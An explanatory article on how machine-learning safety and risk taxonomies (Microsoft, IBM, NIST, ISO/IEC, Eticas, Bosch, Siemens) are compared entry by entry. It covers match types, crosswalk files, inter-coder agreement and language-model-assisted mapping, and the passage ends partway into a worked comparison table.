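# Comparing machine-learning safety taxonomies entry by entry: overlap, coverage and common origin

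## Failure and hazard taxonomies for machine learning, and why they are compared

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, while an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. Machine-learning systems can fail in ways that older checklists for machinery and software don't cover, and over the past decade researchers, companies and standards bodies have drawn up new lists of failures, hazards and risks. A list that groups its items by some principle is called a taxonomy, and a plain list counts as a flat taxonomy. Dozens now exist, and they differ in what they include, what they call it and how finely they divide it. Comparing two taxonomies entry by entry means looking in one for a counterpart to each item in the other, usually because somebody who relies on one of them wants to know what it omits.

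### The engineer's worksheet

Suppose a safety engineer at a carmaker has to examine a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images. She fills in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet with one row for each way a part of the system can fail. Each row lists the part and its function, the failure, its effect on the car and the people around it, the likely cause, and any existing test or safeguard. Many versions also include three scores from 1 to 10 for how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs, and how hard the failure is to catch in time. She multiplies the scores to rank the rows. A missed stop sign with scores of 9, 3 and 6 comes to 162, so she deals with it before a row that comes to 40.

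All of this works only for failures she has listed. A colleague at the review can dispute a score that is too low, but if she never thought of a failure, there is no score to dispute and probably nobody will design a test for it.

An engineer filling in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet for a relay or a brake hose can list the possible failures from long experience with returned parts. Neural networks have no comparable record, so she takes candidate failures from a published catalogue and asks whether each could happen in her system. Her worksheet then inherits the catalogue's omissions. Some catalogues were themselves produced by FMEA. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* lists the failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The company's red team, the staff who attack its own products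 to find weaknesses, compiled the list by running an FMEA on present and expected agent designs.

### Failure, hazard, harm, risk

An entry is the smallest named item of a taxonomy that a comparison treats as one unit. A failure mode is a way in which a component can fail to do what it should. Safety engineers distinguish failures from hazards and harms. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, gives typical definitions. Harm is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. These definitions come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic control systems. Under them, a hiring model that rejects qualified women does no harm unless injury or damage follows, so a list that uses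 them can leave out discrimination and still cover every harm as defined. Some writers on machine learning instead call the root cause of a failure a hazard.

ISO/IEC define "risk" in two ways. In functional safety, it combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. In the management of organisations, it is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) compares the second definition with the one in the European Union's AI Act, which resembles the first and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Many published lists of AI "risks" follow neither definition closely. The entry "Environmental impacts", for example, names a topic but gives no probability or severity, so the reader has to supply both.

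The differences matter because taxonomies can classify the same event at different stages. For example, a camera network fails to detect a stop sign in fog, and the car drives through the junction and hits a cyclist. One taxonomy lists this under its cause, too few foggy images in the training data. Another lists it under the failure, a missed detection, and a third under the harm, injury to a road user. Comparing the three lists by name would find no match, though all three entries cover the same accident.

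Golpayegani and colleagues divide the chain more finely. They have built an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a computer can query. It would class the network's weakness in fog as a vulnerability, the fog as a risk source, the missed sign as a consequence and the cyclist's injury as an impact. A prankster who put a misleading sticker on the sign would also be a risk source, of the kind the ontology calls a threat. Few published lists make it this clear which link of the chain an entry names.

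### Who writes the lists

Researchers in universities and companies wrote many of them. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, produced an early and influential one at Microsoft and Harvard. More than 200 papers on attacks against machine-learning systems had appeared in two years, and engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up. The group put seventeen entries into two tables. Eleven need an attacker, who might for instance contaminate the training data or copy a model by sending it well-chosen queries. The other six need none:

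- reward hacking, where a system exploits the difference between the reward its designers stated and the one they meant;
- side effects, where it disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal;
- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from conditions in testing;
- natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that the system happens to get wrong;
- common corruption, such as noise or fog in an image;
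- incomplete testing, where nobody tried the system in the conditions it was meant for.

Two of the seventeen entries use stop signs as examples. The backdoor attack entry describes a street-sign classifier that researchers rigged to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a particular sticker. The incomplete testing entry describes a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. In the second case, the network that processes the camera images has arguably not failed, since there is no sign for it to detect, but the car still does not stop. An engineer would therefore leave this case out of a list of the network's failures but would have to include it in a list of the car's.

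The list also uses "failure mode", the term in its title, loosely. The failure-mode column of an FMEA worksheet is for ways in which a component fails to do its job. Incomplete testing is a lapse by the developers, and model stealing is something an outsider does to a model that is answering queries as its makers intended, so neither belongs there. The list is meant to give engineers, security staff and lawyers a shared vocabulary, and the mixture does little harm to that purpose, but an engineer cannot copy the entries straight into her worksheet. For most of them, she has to work out what the network would do wrong.

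Siva Kumar and colleagues called their text a living document that might be incomplete. Microsoft changed its software development process to include it, and also used the 2019 list to structure *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, its guidance for staff who look for weaknesses in a design. The list is now a historical document and has no entry for a chatbot that invents facts.

Microsoft's later list for agents shows how quickly such a document can age. The first version dates from April 2025. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven entries after a year of attacks on working systems, which confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others and revealed failures the team had not expected. Not all seven entries describe new failures. At least one, attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, had no real precedent in the first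 version, but another, goal hijacking, separates out something that the older entry on compromised agents had covered loosely.

Companies also publish lists for their customers. IBM's AI Risk Atlas grew out of a white paper by the company's AI ethics board and, according to Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) in *AI Risk Atlas*, draws on earlier research, real cases and experts. It sorts risks by where they originate: in the input, during inference (when the trained model processes a request), in the output, or outside the technology altogether. A year later, Golpayegani and colleagues count a further group for agents. IBM's customers decide which entries apply to their use of AI, plan a response to those, and can record that they judged the rest irrelevant. The record is some evidence of diligence, but only about risks that the Atlas names, and on the public page of its *AI risk atlas*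 IBM claims to cover only "some of the risks".

Standards bodies and governments make up the third group. The ISO/IEC report is for engineers who build AI into safety functions, and its chapter on risk factors covers matters that suit a car or a factory robot:

- the level of automation;
- how far people can understand the model's workings;
- complex or changing environments;
- malicious inputs;
- faults in the hardware;
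- the maturity of the technology.

It also has a clause on applying process FMEA to model training. Process FMEA is the variant that examines the steps in making a product. In April 2026, ISO and IEC closed the comment period on a draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples of application.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for a different reader. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its volume on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, names twelve risk areas for organisations of any sort:

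1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation (confident false statements)
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization
7. human-AI configuration, which includes excessive trust in a system
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
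12. value chain and component integration

NIST labels each area by its outcome, its object or its source, whichever seemed to fit, so the list puts a source of risk (the twelfth area) on the same level as a kind of harm (the fifth). NIST deliberately limited the list to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It adds that some risks of generative AI are unknown and that later editions may include more. Our engineer would not find fog on the list, because it covers generative AI and a network that detects signs is not generative.

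### What people hope to learn from a comparison

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of such lists, held 74 of them in its March 2026 edition. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, found 43 through a systematic search and a first round of expert advice, and added 31 that people recommended between May 2024 and December 2025. All but five of the 74 documents appeared after 2020. The team extracted 1,725 entries from them, but these describe far fewer separate dangers, because many of the lists overlap and because a broad category such as "privacy risks" and a subcategory such as leaking sensitive information each count as one entry.

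Entry names don't reliably show how much two taxonomies overlap. Slattery and colleagues borrow the psychology term "jingle jangle fallacies" for using the same name for different things or different names for the same thing. For example, "privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data in one taxonomy and to freedom from government surveillance in another.

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one taxonomy to those of another. IBM maintains a large one in its open-source AI Atlas Nexus. Some users want it because they have already labelled their datasets and models under one scheme and would like to adopt a second without starting again. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows 556 entries from several taxonomies loaded together. One of them is "Evasion attack", in which somebody slightly alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. IBM links it to NIST's "Information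 Security" as a broader entry and to five others as related entries, but to none as an exact match.

Some links connect risks at different points in the causal chain. Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce the Atlas page for hallucination, which gives two related risks. One is NIST's "confabulation", plainly the same thing under another name. The other is "Overreliance", from the software-security organisation OWASP's list of security risks. Hallucination is something a model produces, whereas overreliance is something its users do, and NIST files it under human-AI configuration. The link is a helpful pointer for readers, but counting it as a match would overstate how much the two lists agree.

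People who count matches between taxonomies, rather than only translating between them, generally hope for one of two things. The first is to find gaps. Slattery and colleagues argue that a set of partly overlapping frameworks can hide vulnerabilities, since a company may plan only for the few risks on its chosen list. They report that some subjects appear in very few frameworks (the welfare of AI systems in 3% of them). An engineer who has worked from the 2019 Microsoft and Harvard list, for example, has no row for a fault in the chip that runs the network. The ISO/IEC report has a heading on AI hardware, so she adds the row. Finding one such gap may make the comparison worthwhile, whatever the overall percentage of matches.

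An engineer may also compare taxonomies for reassurance that her own list is nearly complete. If other lists contain only failures she already has, she can reasonably conclude that little is missing, provided the lists were compiled independently, but often they were not. Siva Kumar and colleagues, for example, illustrate their entry on side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. They take the passage word for word from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, so finding side effects in both documents is not independent evidence that her list is complete.

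## Deciding whether two entries match

To count the entries that two taxonomies share, someone has to compare them in pairs and decide which are the same. The finished crosswalk shows those decisions but usually little of the reasoning. Suppose our engineer wants to compare the 2019 Microsoft and Harvard list, which has seventeen entries, with IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which has 67 in IBM's own software library. She has to settle several questions before she can mark any pair as a match.

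### From two lists to candidate pairs

First, she should write down what the crosswalk is for. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guide to comparing security and privacy documents, criticises the common practice of mapping one document to another as an abstract exercise with no stated purpose. It gives the example of a link between a standard's "Identity Governance" control and NIST's "Account Management" control. (A control is a measure that an organisation takes to keep a risk in check.) Without going back to both documents, a reader can't tell whether the two controls are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. A mapper who wants to point readers to useful material can link entries that are only loosely related. But the engineer wants to find failures that her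 worksheet lacks, and a loose link can make a missing failure look covered.

Then she has to settle which version of each list she is comparing. Golpayegani and colleagues built their ontology, which follows the EU's AI Act, while the EU was still negotiating the text, and worked through seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024. Company taxonomies change too. Version 2.0.0 of the taxonomy from Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, had an entry for the leakage of personally identifiable information. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes version 3.0.0, where the entry has a wider meaning and a new name, "sensitive information leakage". An exact match between the old entry and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" is too strong for the new one. Eticas redirects the old identifier to the new entry, so links keep working,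 but an old match now leads, without warning, to an entry with a different meaning.

Even when both lists have numbered entries, the engineer has to decide which level to compare, and keep to it. Eticas has 70 active "subcategories", one for each test protocol. If the auditors need two different methods to assess a risk, they split it, and if they would always test two risks together, they merge them. Beneath the subcategories are "mechanisms", the concrete ways a risk shows up. Leakage has four, including a model repeating what somebody typed into it earlier and a model reciting its training data. Another taxonomy could give each of those its own entry.

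Some sources are reports in running prose, so someone has to extract the entries before comparing them. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) used language models to help extract published measures against AI risk. The models invented some items, merged others and left some out, so people reviewed every classification.

She compares meanings only now, and she needs the definitions as well as the names to do it. The definitions show that the "perturbation attack" in the 2019 list is much the same as IBM's "evasion attack". The 2019 list also has a separate entry for the same attack in the physical world, such as specially made glasses that fool a face-recognition camera, and IBM's entry arguably covers that as well. If it does, two entries in the 2019 list match one of IBM's, as also happens among lists written for driving.

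Comparing 17 entries with 67 others gives 1,139 possible pairs, too many to read with equal care, so most mappers work from a shortlist. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a tutorial for its AI Atlas Nexus software, shows two ways to produce one automatically. The software can compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers, or ask a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM labels this feature experimental and says human verification of the results is essential.

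This kind of verification catches false matches much better than missing ones. A reviewer who checks only the proposed pairs never sees a match that the software failed to propose, so the other taxonomy will seem not to cover that entry. The engineer can guard against this by searching the whole of the other taxonomy by hand for each entry left without a match.

### Kinds of match

Mappers record how two entries relate, because a plain yes or no is too crude for most pairs. The most common vocabulary for this is SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for linking thesauri, classification schemes and taxonomies on the web, defined in *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009). It has five match types. An exact match means that either entry could replace the other almost anywhere, and a close match means that it could do so for some purposes. A broad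 match links an entry to a wider one, and a narrow match links it to a narrower one. A related match links entries that are connected although neither contains the other.

The distinction between exact and close matches is important when people chain crosswalks together. If entry A is an exact match for B, and B for C, the SKOS rules let software infer that A is an exact match for C. The rules don't allow this for close matches, because several small differences can add up to a large one.

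Compliance staff, who have to show that a company meets several standards, often use set relations instead. Scarfone and colleagues define this as one of several mapping styles. The mapper treats each entry as a set and decides whether the first is a subset of the second, is a superset of it, equals it, intersects with it, or has no relationship to it.

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses this method to link NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to a large catalogue of controls. Each row gives a relation and a number for its strength. The first element of NIST's framework requires policies for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. One control repeats that requirement almost word for word but extends it to "autonomous technologies", so the NIST element is a subset of the control, with strength 10. The same element intersects with a control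 on standard operating procedures, with strength 8.

"Intersects with" links accumulate quickly. NIST's element on matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance has eleven links, and ten of them are of this kind. A large enough catalogue will contain something that intersects with almost any element, so a link alone is little evidence that the catalogue covers the element.

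The two vocabularies only partly correspond. Most entries in the table below come from the lists already discussed. The labels are illustrative, except in the third row, where IBM itself records the NIST entry as broader.

| How the entries relate | SKOS match type | Set relation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cover the same cases | exact | equal | IBM's "hallucination" and NIST's "confabulation" |
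| They cover nearly the same cases | close | usually intersects with | "perturbation attack" (2019 list) and IBM's "evasion attack" |
| The second is wider | broad | subset of | IBM's "evasion attack" and NIST's "information security" |
| The second is narrower | narrow | superset of | the same pair in reverse |
| Each covers some cases that the other lacks | no type of its own | intersects with | "errors in bad weather" and "missed detections" |
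| They are connected but share no cases | related | no relationship | "hallucination" and "overreliance" |

In SKOS, a mapper has to record partial overlap as "close" or "related", and two mappers may choose differently. Set relations can give a cause and its effect the same result as two unrelated entries. The result also depends on what the sets contain. If an entry stands for all the accidents in which it plays a part, then "too few foggy training images" and "injury to a road user" intersect, because the cyclist's accident in the fog belongs to both. If the entries stand for a kind of fault and a kind of injury, they share nothing. A mapper who uses set relations therefore needs to state what the sets contain.

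### Writing the match down

IBM stores the mappings of AI Atlas Nexus in a file format called SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. An SSSOM file is a plain table under a short block of information about the whole set: an identifier, a description, a licence, a date, and a key to the abbreviations for each taxonomy. Each row of the table holds one match. IBM's tutorial builds a sample row with these contents:

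- the new entry, "Violent Crimes", and its identifier;
- the match type, which here is SKOS's related match;
- the existing entry, "Harmful output", from the AI Risk Atlas;
- the justification, "manual mapping curation";
- the author's email address;
- the date, 31 March 2025;
- a comment, "A sample mapping".

The justification records how somebody made the match (here by hand), so a reader can separate human judgements from automatic proposals. It does not explain why the two entries are related. The only place for that in IBM's row is the comment, where a careful mapper would write something like "both cover advice that helps somebody commit an assault, but the Atlas entry also covers insults". A second sample row links "Nonviolent Crimes" to the same Atlas entry with the label "see also", which isn't a SKOS match type, so anyone counting matches should leave such rows out.

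The sample file also shows how easily version information gets lost. Its key gives version numbers for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and for OWASP's list of security risks. For the MIT AI Risk Repository and IBM's own Atlas it gives only web addresses, and the contents of both sites have changed over time. Each row's date helps a little, since a reader could in principle look up what the site contained on that day.

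Mappers also need to record the entries for which they found no counterpart. If an entry is missing from the file, a reader can't tell whether somebody searched and found nothing or nobody has searched yet. Mappers can record the first case with "no relationship", a term in the set vocabulary. Eticas does something similar in its test plans, which show an empty slot for a mechanism that the firm recognises but can't yet test. An engineer looking for gaps could likewise list the unmatched entries with the date of the search, and that list may be the most useful part of the crosswalk for her.

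### One entry and its ten mappings

Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish one entry in full, under the identifier "disparate-impact-protected-groups". It covers systems that produce systematically different, typically worse, outcomes for people in protected groups, such as those defined by race, gender, age or disability. The entry lists four mechanisms: compounded disadvantage for people in more than one group, barriers for disabled people, poorer service for some groups, and unequal allocation of things such as jobs and credit. Eticas maps it to ten entries in eight frameworks.

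| Framework | Entry | Match type |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | close |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1.3, unequal performance across groups | close |
| NIST's generative AI list | harmful bias and homogenization | broad |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | harmful bias | close |
| EU AI Act | Article 5(1)(c), ban on social scoring | close |
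| EU AI Act | Article 10, data governance for high-risk systems | close |
| W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary | discrimination | close |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation | control A.5.2, impact assessment | close |
| AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk types from laws and company policies | discrimination and bias, protected characteristics | close |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | output fairness | close |

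Nine of the ten matches are close, one is broad and none is exact because, according to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. The ISO/IEC control tells an organisation to conduct an impact assessment. A company can conduct the assessment and keep rejecting disabled applicants, or skip it and still treat everybody fairly. If a crosswalk equated the two, an auditor could mark the harm as addressed because the paperwork exists.

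This is a good argument, but Eticas doesn't apply it fully. If a harm and an assessment are different kinds of thing, they aren't nearly interchangeable either, so "related" would be a better label for the ISO/IEC control than "close". The same is true of Article 10, which imposes a duty to manage data well. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the ban on social scoring as a distinct and narrower anchor, which suggests a narrow or related match. MIT's entry on unequal performance corresponds mainly to one of the four mechanisms, poorer service for some groups, so it looks narrow too. With those four changes, five of the ten mappings would still be close, though another mapper could reasonably dispute any of the changes.

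Eticas doesn't always follow its own rule. In the same paper, it maps the old entry on leakage of personal information as an exact match to "Prevent PII leakage", a control in the compliance standard AIUC-1. It also calls that entry a close match to NIST's "data privacy", although NIST's area covers unauthorised use of personal data as well as leaks. NIST's "harmful bias or homogenization" is likewise wider than the disparate-impact entry, but Eticas labels that match "broad". These inconsistencies are small, and most crosswalks probably contain some, but they affect the totals in the coverage tables that Eticas builds from its mappings.

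Eticas sells audits, so it has a reason to link entries generously. Its paper advertises that mapping a risk once gives an auditor evidence under seven frameworks, which will appeal to a client who has to satisfy several of them. The caution in the disparate-impact entry runs against that interest, and the firm presents it as a matter of credibility. Anyone can look up and dispute the mappings for the 32 subcategories that Eticas publishes, but the firm keeps the other 38, which it calls "emerging", private.

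### Would a second person make the same matches?

Eticas's own auditors make and revise its mappings by hand, so an outsider cannot tell how many of them another competent person would have made. The usual test is to have a second coder judge the same pairs without seeing the first coder's answers, and then measure how far the two agree.

Simple percentages of agreement are misleading here because most pairs of entries obviously don't match. Suppose the engineer and a colleague each judge the same 200 candidate pairs. Each finds 18 matches, but only 8 are the same pairs, and they both reject 172 pairs. They therefore agree on 180 of the 200 pairs, or 90%, even though each rejected more than half of the other's matches.

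Now suppose that each of them had scattered 18 matches at random. Both would say "match" for a given pair with a probability of 0.09 × 0.09, and both would say "no match" with a probability of 0.91 × 0.91. Together that comes to about 0.84, so they would agree on 84% of the pairs without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, shows how much of the remaining distance they covered:

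κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* makes the same point about security controls, where 85% accuracy can go with a kappa of 0.4 if most controls fall into a few categories. It describes 0.4 as near-random, which is too harsh, since 0.4 is about the border between "fair" and "moderate" on the usual verbal scales.

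If the engineer had worked alone, her crosswalk would have had 18 matches, and a reader couldn't have known that her colleague would confirm fewer than half of them. A mapping by one team with no second coder is therefore weak evidence about how much two taxonomies overlap, however careful the team was. It can still help someone who will read both entries anyway.

Agreement between coders is also limited as evidence, because two people from the same company, with the same training and the same half-stated idea of what counts as a match, can agree on a mistake. Agreement with a coder from outside is stronger evidence. Some groups settle matches through discussion instead. Golpayegani and colleagues, for example, brought their terms into the W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary through a consensus process in its community group. Discussion probably improves the result, but unless someone keeps the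 original votes, the record of how hard the decisions were is lost.

Published agreement figures for this kind of work vary a lot. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, a language model and several people judged whether passages in company documents acknowledged any AI risk. Kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders, and from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human. For the harder question of which of MIT's 24 risk categories a passage belonged to, a human checked the model's labels with the model's evidence in view. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it doesn't provide an independent second opinion, because people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion they have already seen.

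*LITMUS* (2026), which links uses of AI to entries in risk taxonomies, measured how well human raters and a language model agreed on whether a risk was relevant. In a sample of 50 cases, agreement was 0.552 on AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to uneven category sizes. The human raters did not fully agree with each other either.

### Language models as mappers

Dozens of taxonomies produce thousands of possible pairs, which is a reason to consider having a language model do all the matching. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) tested this approach at the Japan AI Safety Institute. They compared policy documents, which are looser than lists of failures, so their numbers may not carry over exactly. They used a pivot scheme, a third set of categories into which a mapper sorts the contents of both documents. Its fifteen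 categories were kinds of AI safety activity, such as red-teaming, data quality and international cooperation.

ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities from ten documents and assigned each activity to one of the fifteen categories. Five other models, from Mistral, Alibaba (Qwen), Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, then received the same extracted activities and the same instructions. Each comparison paired the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with one of the other nine documents. For each category, a model summarised what the two documents contained, described the differences and gave a similarity score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical), which produced 135 scores per model.

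The choice of model affected the scores substantially. The models disagreed most on content authentication, which covers techniques such as watermarking, and Nvidia's model tended to differ most from the rest. Semitsu and colleagues suggest combining several models or taking a majority vote. Their test kept the extraction stage fixed, so it did not measure extraction errors, which are the errors Saeri and colleagues ran into.

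The scoring rule is also flawed because it gives a category a score of 0 both when the two documents differ and when one of them doesn't cover the subject, so readers can't tell a disagreement from a gap.

Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs, comparing the UK agenda with the 2023 US executive order on AI and with America's AI Action Plan of 2025. On average, the models' scores differed from the humans' by between 1 and 2 points on the six-level scale. Semitsu and colleagues report high agreement among the humans and conclude that models should produce drafts for people to review.

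The paper doesn't report kappa, but it can be calculated from the 90 human scores, which are all printed. The first two researchers gave the same score in only 10 of 30 cases, for a kappa of 0.18. The other two pairings have kappas of 0.29 and 0.48. Ordinary kappa is a poor fit for a graded scale because it treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 5. Weighting disagreements by the square of the distance between scores raises the three values to 0.71, 0.55 and 0.68. So the researchers mostly agreed about which categories were more alike, but disagreed about the exact scores.

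Any two of the humans differed by 0.57 to 0.90 points on average, depending on the pair. When comparing the UK agenda and the American plan on international cooperation, for example, the three people gave scores of 4, 5 and 2. At best, a model was hardly further from a human than one human was from another.

Counting matches requires a cutoff on such a scale. If a score of 3, "partially consistent", or higher counts as a match, the first researcher finds 16 matches in 30 cases, the second 15 and the third 12. The overlap is 53%, 50% or 40%, depending on who did the scoring, and all three agree on only 10 matches. All three worked from the same extracted activities and the models' summaries. Three people working from the original documents would probably have differed more.

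In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to sort more than 950 laws, policies and other governance documents into several taxonomies, including MIT's list of risks. The collection had grown to more than 1,000 documents by CSET's April 2026 update, which has the same title. Six documents are enough to rule out a bad model, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often a good one makes mistakes across 950, especially in risk categories that rarely appear in the six.

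According to a second-hand summary in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the April update also replaced a five-point coverage scale with a three-point one (none, minimal or good) because the shorter scale was more reliable. Coders will also agree more often on match types if they only have to choose between "match", "partial" and "none", but the crosswalk then no longer records whether a match is broad or narrow, and so which list is finer.

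The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also warns that the model tended to find coverage where there was none when a document used the language of governance, and it asks readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. This is much the same mistake as matching two entries by their names. The bias is worse than random noise because a vote among several models won't remove it if they all share it. In the first round, CSET listed "governance failure" among the three most covered risks, a result the bias could inflate. The welfare of AI systems and the risks of several AI systems interacting were among the least covered. Those low results are probably more reliable, because the bias makes coverage look higher than it is.

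## A worked comparison: lists of safety concerns for driving perception

The engineer's network finds traffic signs in camera images, and engineers at Bosch have written two lists of safety concerns for such networks. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes nine "safety concerns" about deep neural networks (networks with many layers) in the software that interprets a car's surroundings. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) turns the nine into fourteen after feedback from other engineers, and includes a table that links the old entries to the new ones. Two of its four authors also worked on the first list, so they should know what the original entries meant.

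A safety concern, as Abrecht and colleagues define it, is the source of a weakness in the network. When some condition triggers the weakness, the network gives a wrong output, and the car may do something dangerous. In one of their examples, a car encounters an unfamiliar road sign that means stop. The lack of similar signs in the training data is the safety concern, the sign at the roadside is the trigger, and the failure to recognise it is the wrong output. Driving on would be the dangerous behaviour. But if the network mistakes the sign for another one that also means stop, the car stops as it should.

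This chain comes from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards from road vehicles that are working as designed. An engineer's worksheet records the wrong output as the failure and the safety concern as its cause. Abrecht and colleagues list causes because the same wrong output can need different remedies depending on the cause. A network may miss a stop sign because of a misleading sticker or because its training data lacked that type of sign, and adding more pictures of the sign would mainly help with the second problem.

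### From nine concerns to fourteen

The table below follows the published map, with a short explanation of each entry. "Operational design domain" is the industry's term for the conditions in which a driving system should work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day.

| 2020 entry | 2024 entry | Change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | same | the world changes after training |
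| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | same | nobody can trace how the network reaches an output |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | same | too few examples to know how the network handles rare events |
| Brittleness | Brittleness | same | small changes to an image change the output a lot |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | same | test images resemble training images, so scores look too good |
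| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | same | wrong labels teach errors and distort test scores |
| Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world | Highly limited specifiability of operational design domain | extended | no description of driving conditions can be complete |
| (same entry) | Insufficient coverage of the open-world operational design domain | extended | a finite dataset misses some conditions |
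| (same entry) | Susceptibility to data biases | extended | imbalances in the data shape the network in unwanted ways |
| (same entry) | Domain mismatch | extended | development data differ from what the car's sensors deliver |
| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | extended | the network's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | extended | average scores treat harmless and dangerous errors alike |
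| none | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | new | design choices have side effects |
| none | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | new | what people want, what they write down and what the network does diverge |

Abrecht and colleagues kept six concerns, extended three and added two. The list grew from nine entries to fourteen, with three of the five extra entries coming from splitting one old entry, "data distribution is not a good approximation of real world", into four. Willers and colleagues had already covered all four parts in their 2020 paragraph on that entry. They wrote that people can describe the real world only through factors such as daylight and weather, and so leave things out. They added that the data may approximate the real world badly, may contain too much of one factor and too little of another, and may ignore small differences in where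 each car's camera sits.

Abrecht and colleagues list domain mismatch separately from distributional shift over time because a team has no control over how the world changes but has a say in which cameras and images it uses for development. They could have combined the two, since either one gives the network data unlike its training data, and software that detects such a change may help with both.

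Some of the six entries labelled "same" are, in SKOS terms, close matches at best. The 2020 entry on rare situations covered events that are both rare and critical to safety. The 2024 entry covers rare cases in general, including unusual patches of pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues note that not every rare case is difficult. The 2024 entry on brittleness adds objects that the network detects in one video frame and loses in the next. An engineer with a worksheet based on the 2020 list should reread the definitions even for entries labelled "same".

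One of the two new entries, on model building, covers training, which Willers and colleagues had treated as a black box. For instance, training a network on deliberately misleading images to make it more resistant to attack can make it worse at ordinary ones. The case for the other new entry, on misalignment, is less obvious. Abrecht and colleagues concede that intentions and requirements arguably belong in systems engineering rather than in a list about networks. They included the entry because a network's behaviour emerges from training, and no written specification fully determines it. Two networks can do equally well by the measure that guided their training and still have quite different weaknesses.

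### Fourteen concerns against twenty-four hazards

The Bosch map joins two versions of one list. For a list from another company, the engineer could turn to *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. *AI Hazard Management* lists 24 "AI hazards", meaning root causes, drawn from the literature of several fields, including safety, security and ethics, and cites Willers and colleagues for some of them. A development team is supposed to go through the list at each stage of a project and strike out whatever doesn't apply, with a written reason. In a trial on a network for detecting dangerous faults in a power grid, Schnitzer and colleagues struck out discriminatory data because the network takes only voltage and current as input.

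The alignment below was made for this reference, and no second coder has checked it. It is meant to help an engineer find causes missing from her worksheet. It uses the 2024 version of the Bosch list and compares individual entries, ignoring how either paper groups them. Comparing 14 entries with 24 gives 336 pairs, few enough to check by hand. Two entries match on a strict reading if their definitions describe essentially the same problem, and on a lenient reading if they share at least some cases.

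| Bosch concern | Siemens hazard | Match type | Counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient coverage of the domain | Insufficient data representation | close | strict and lenient |
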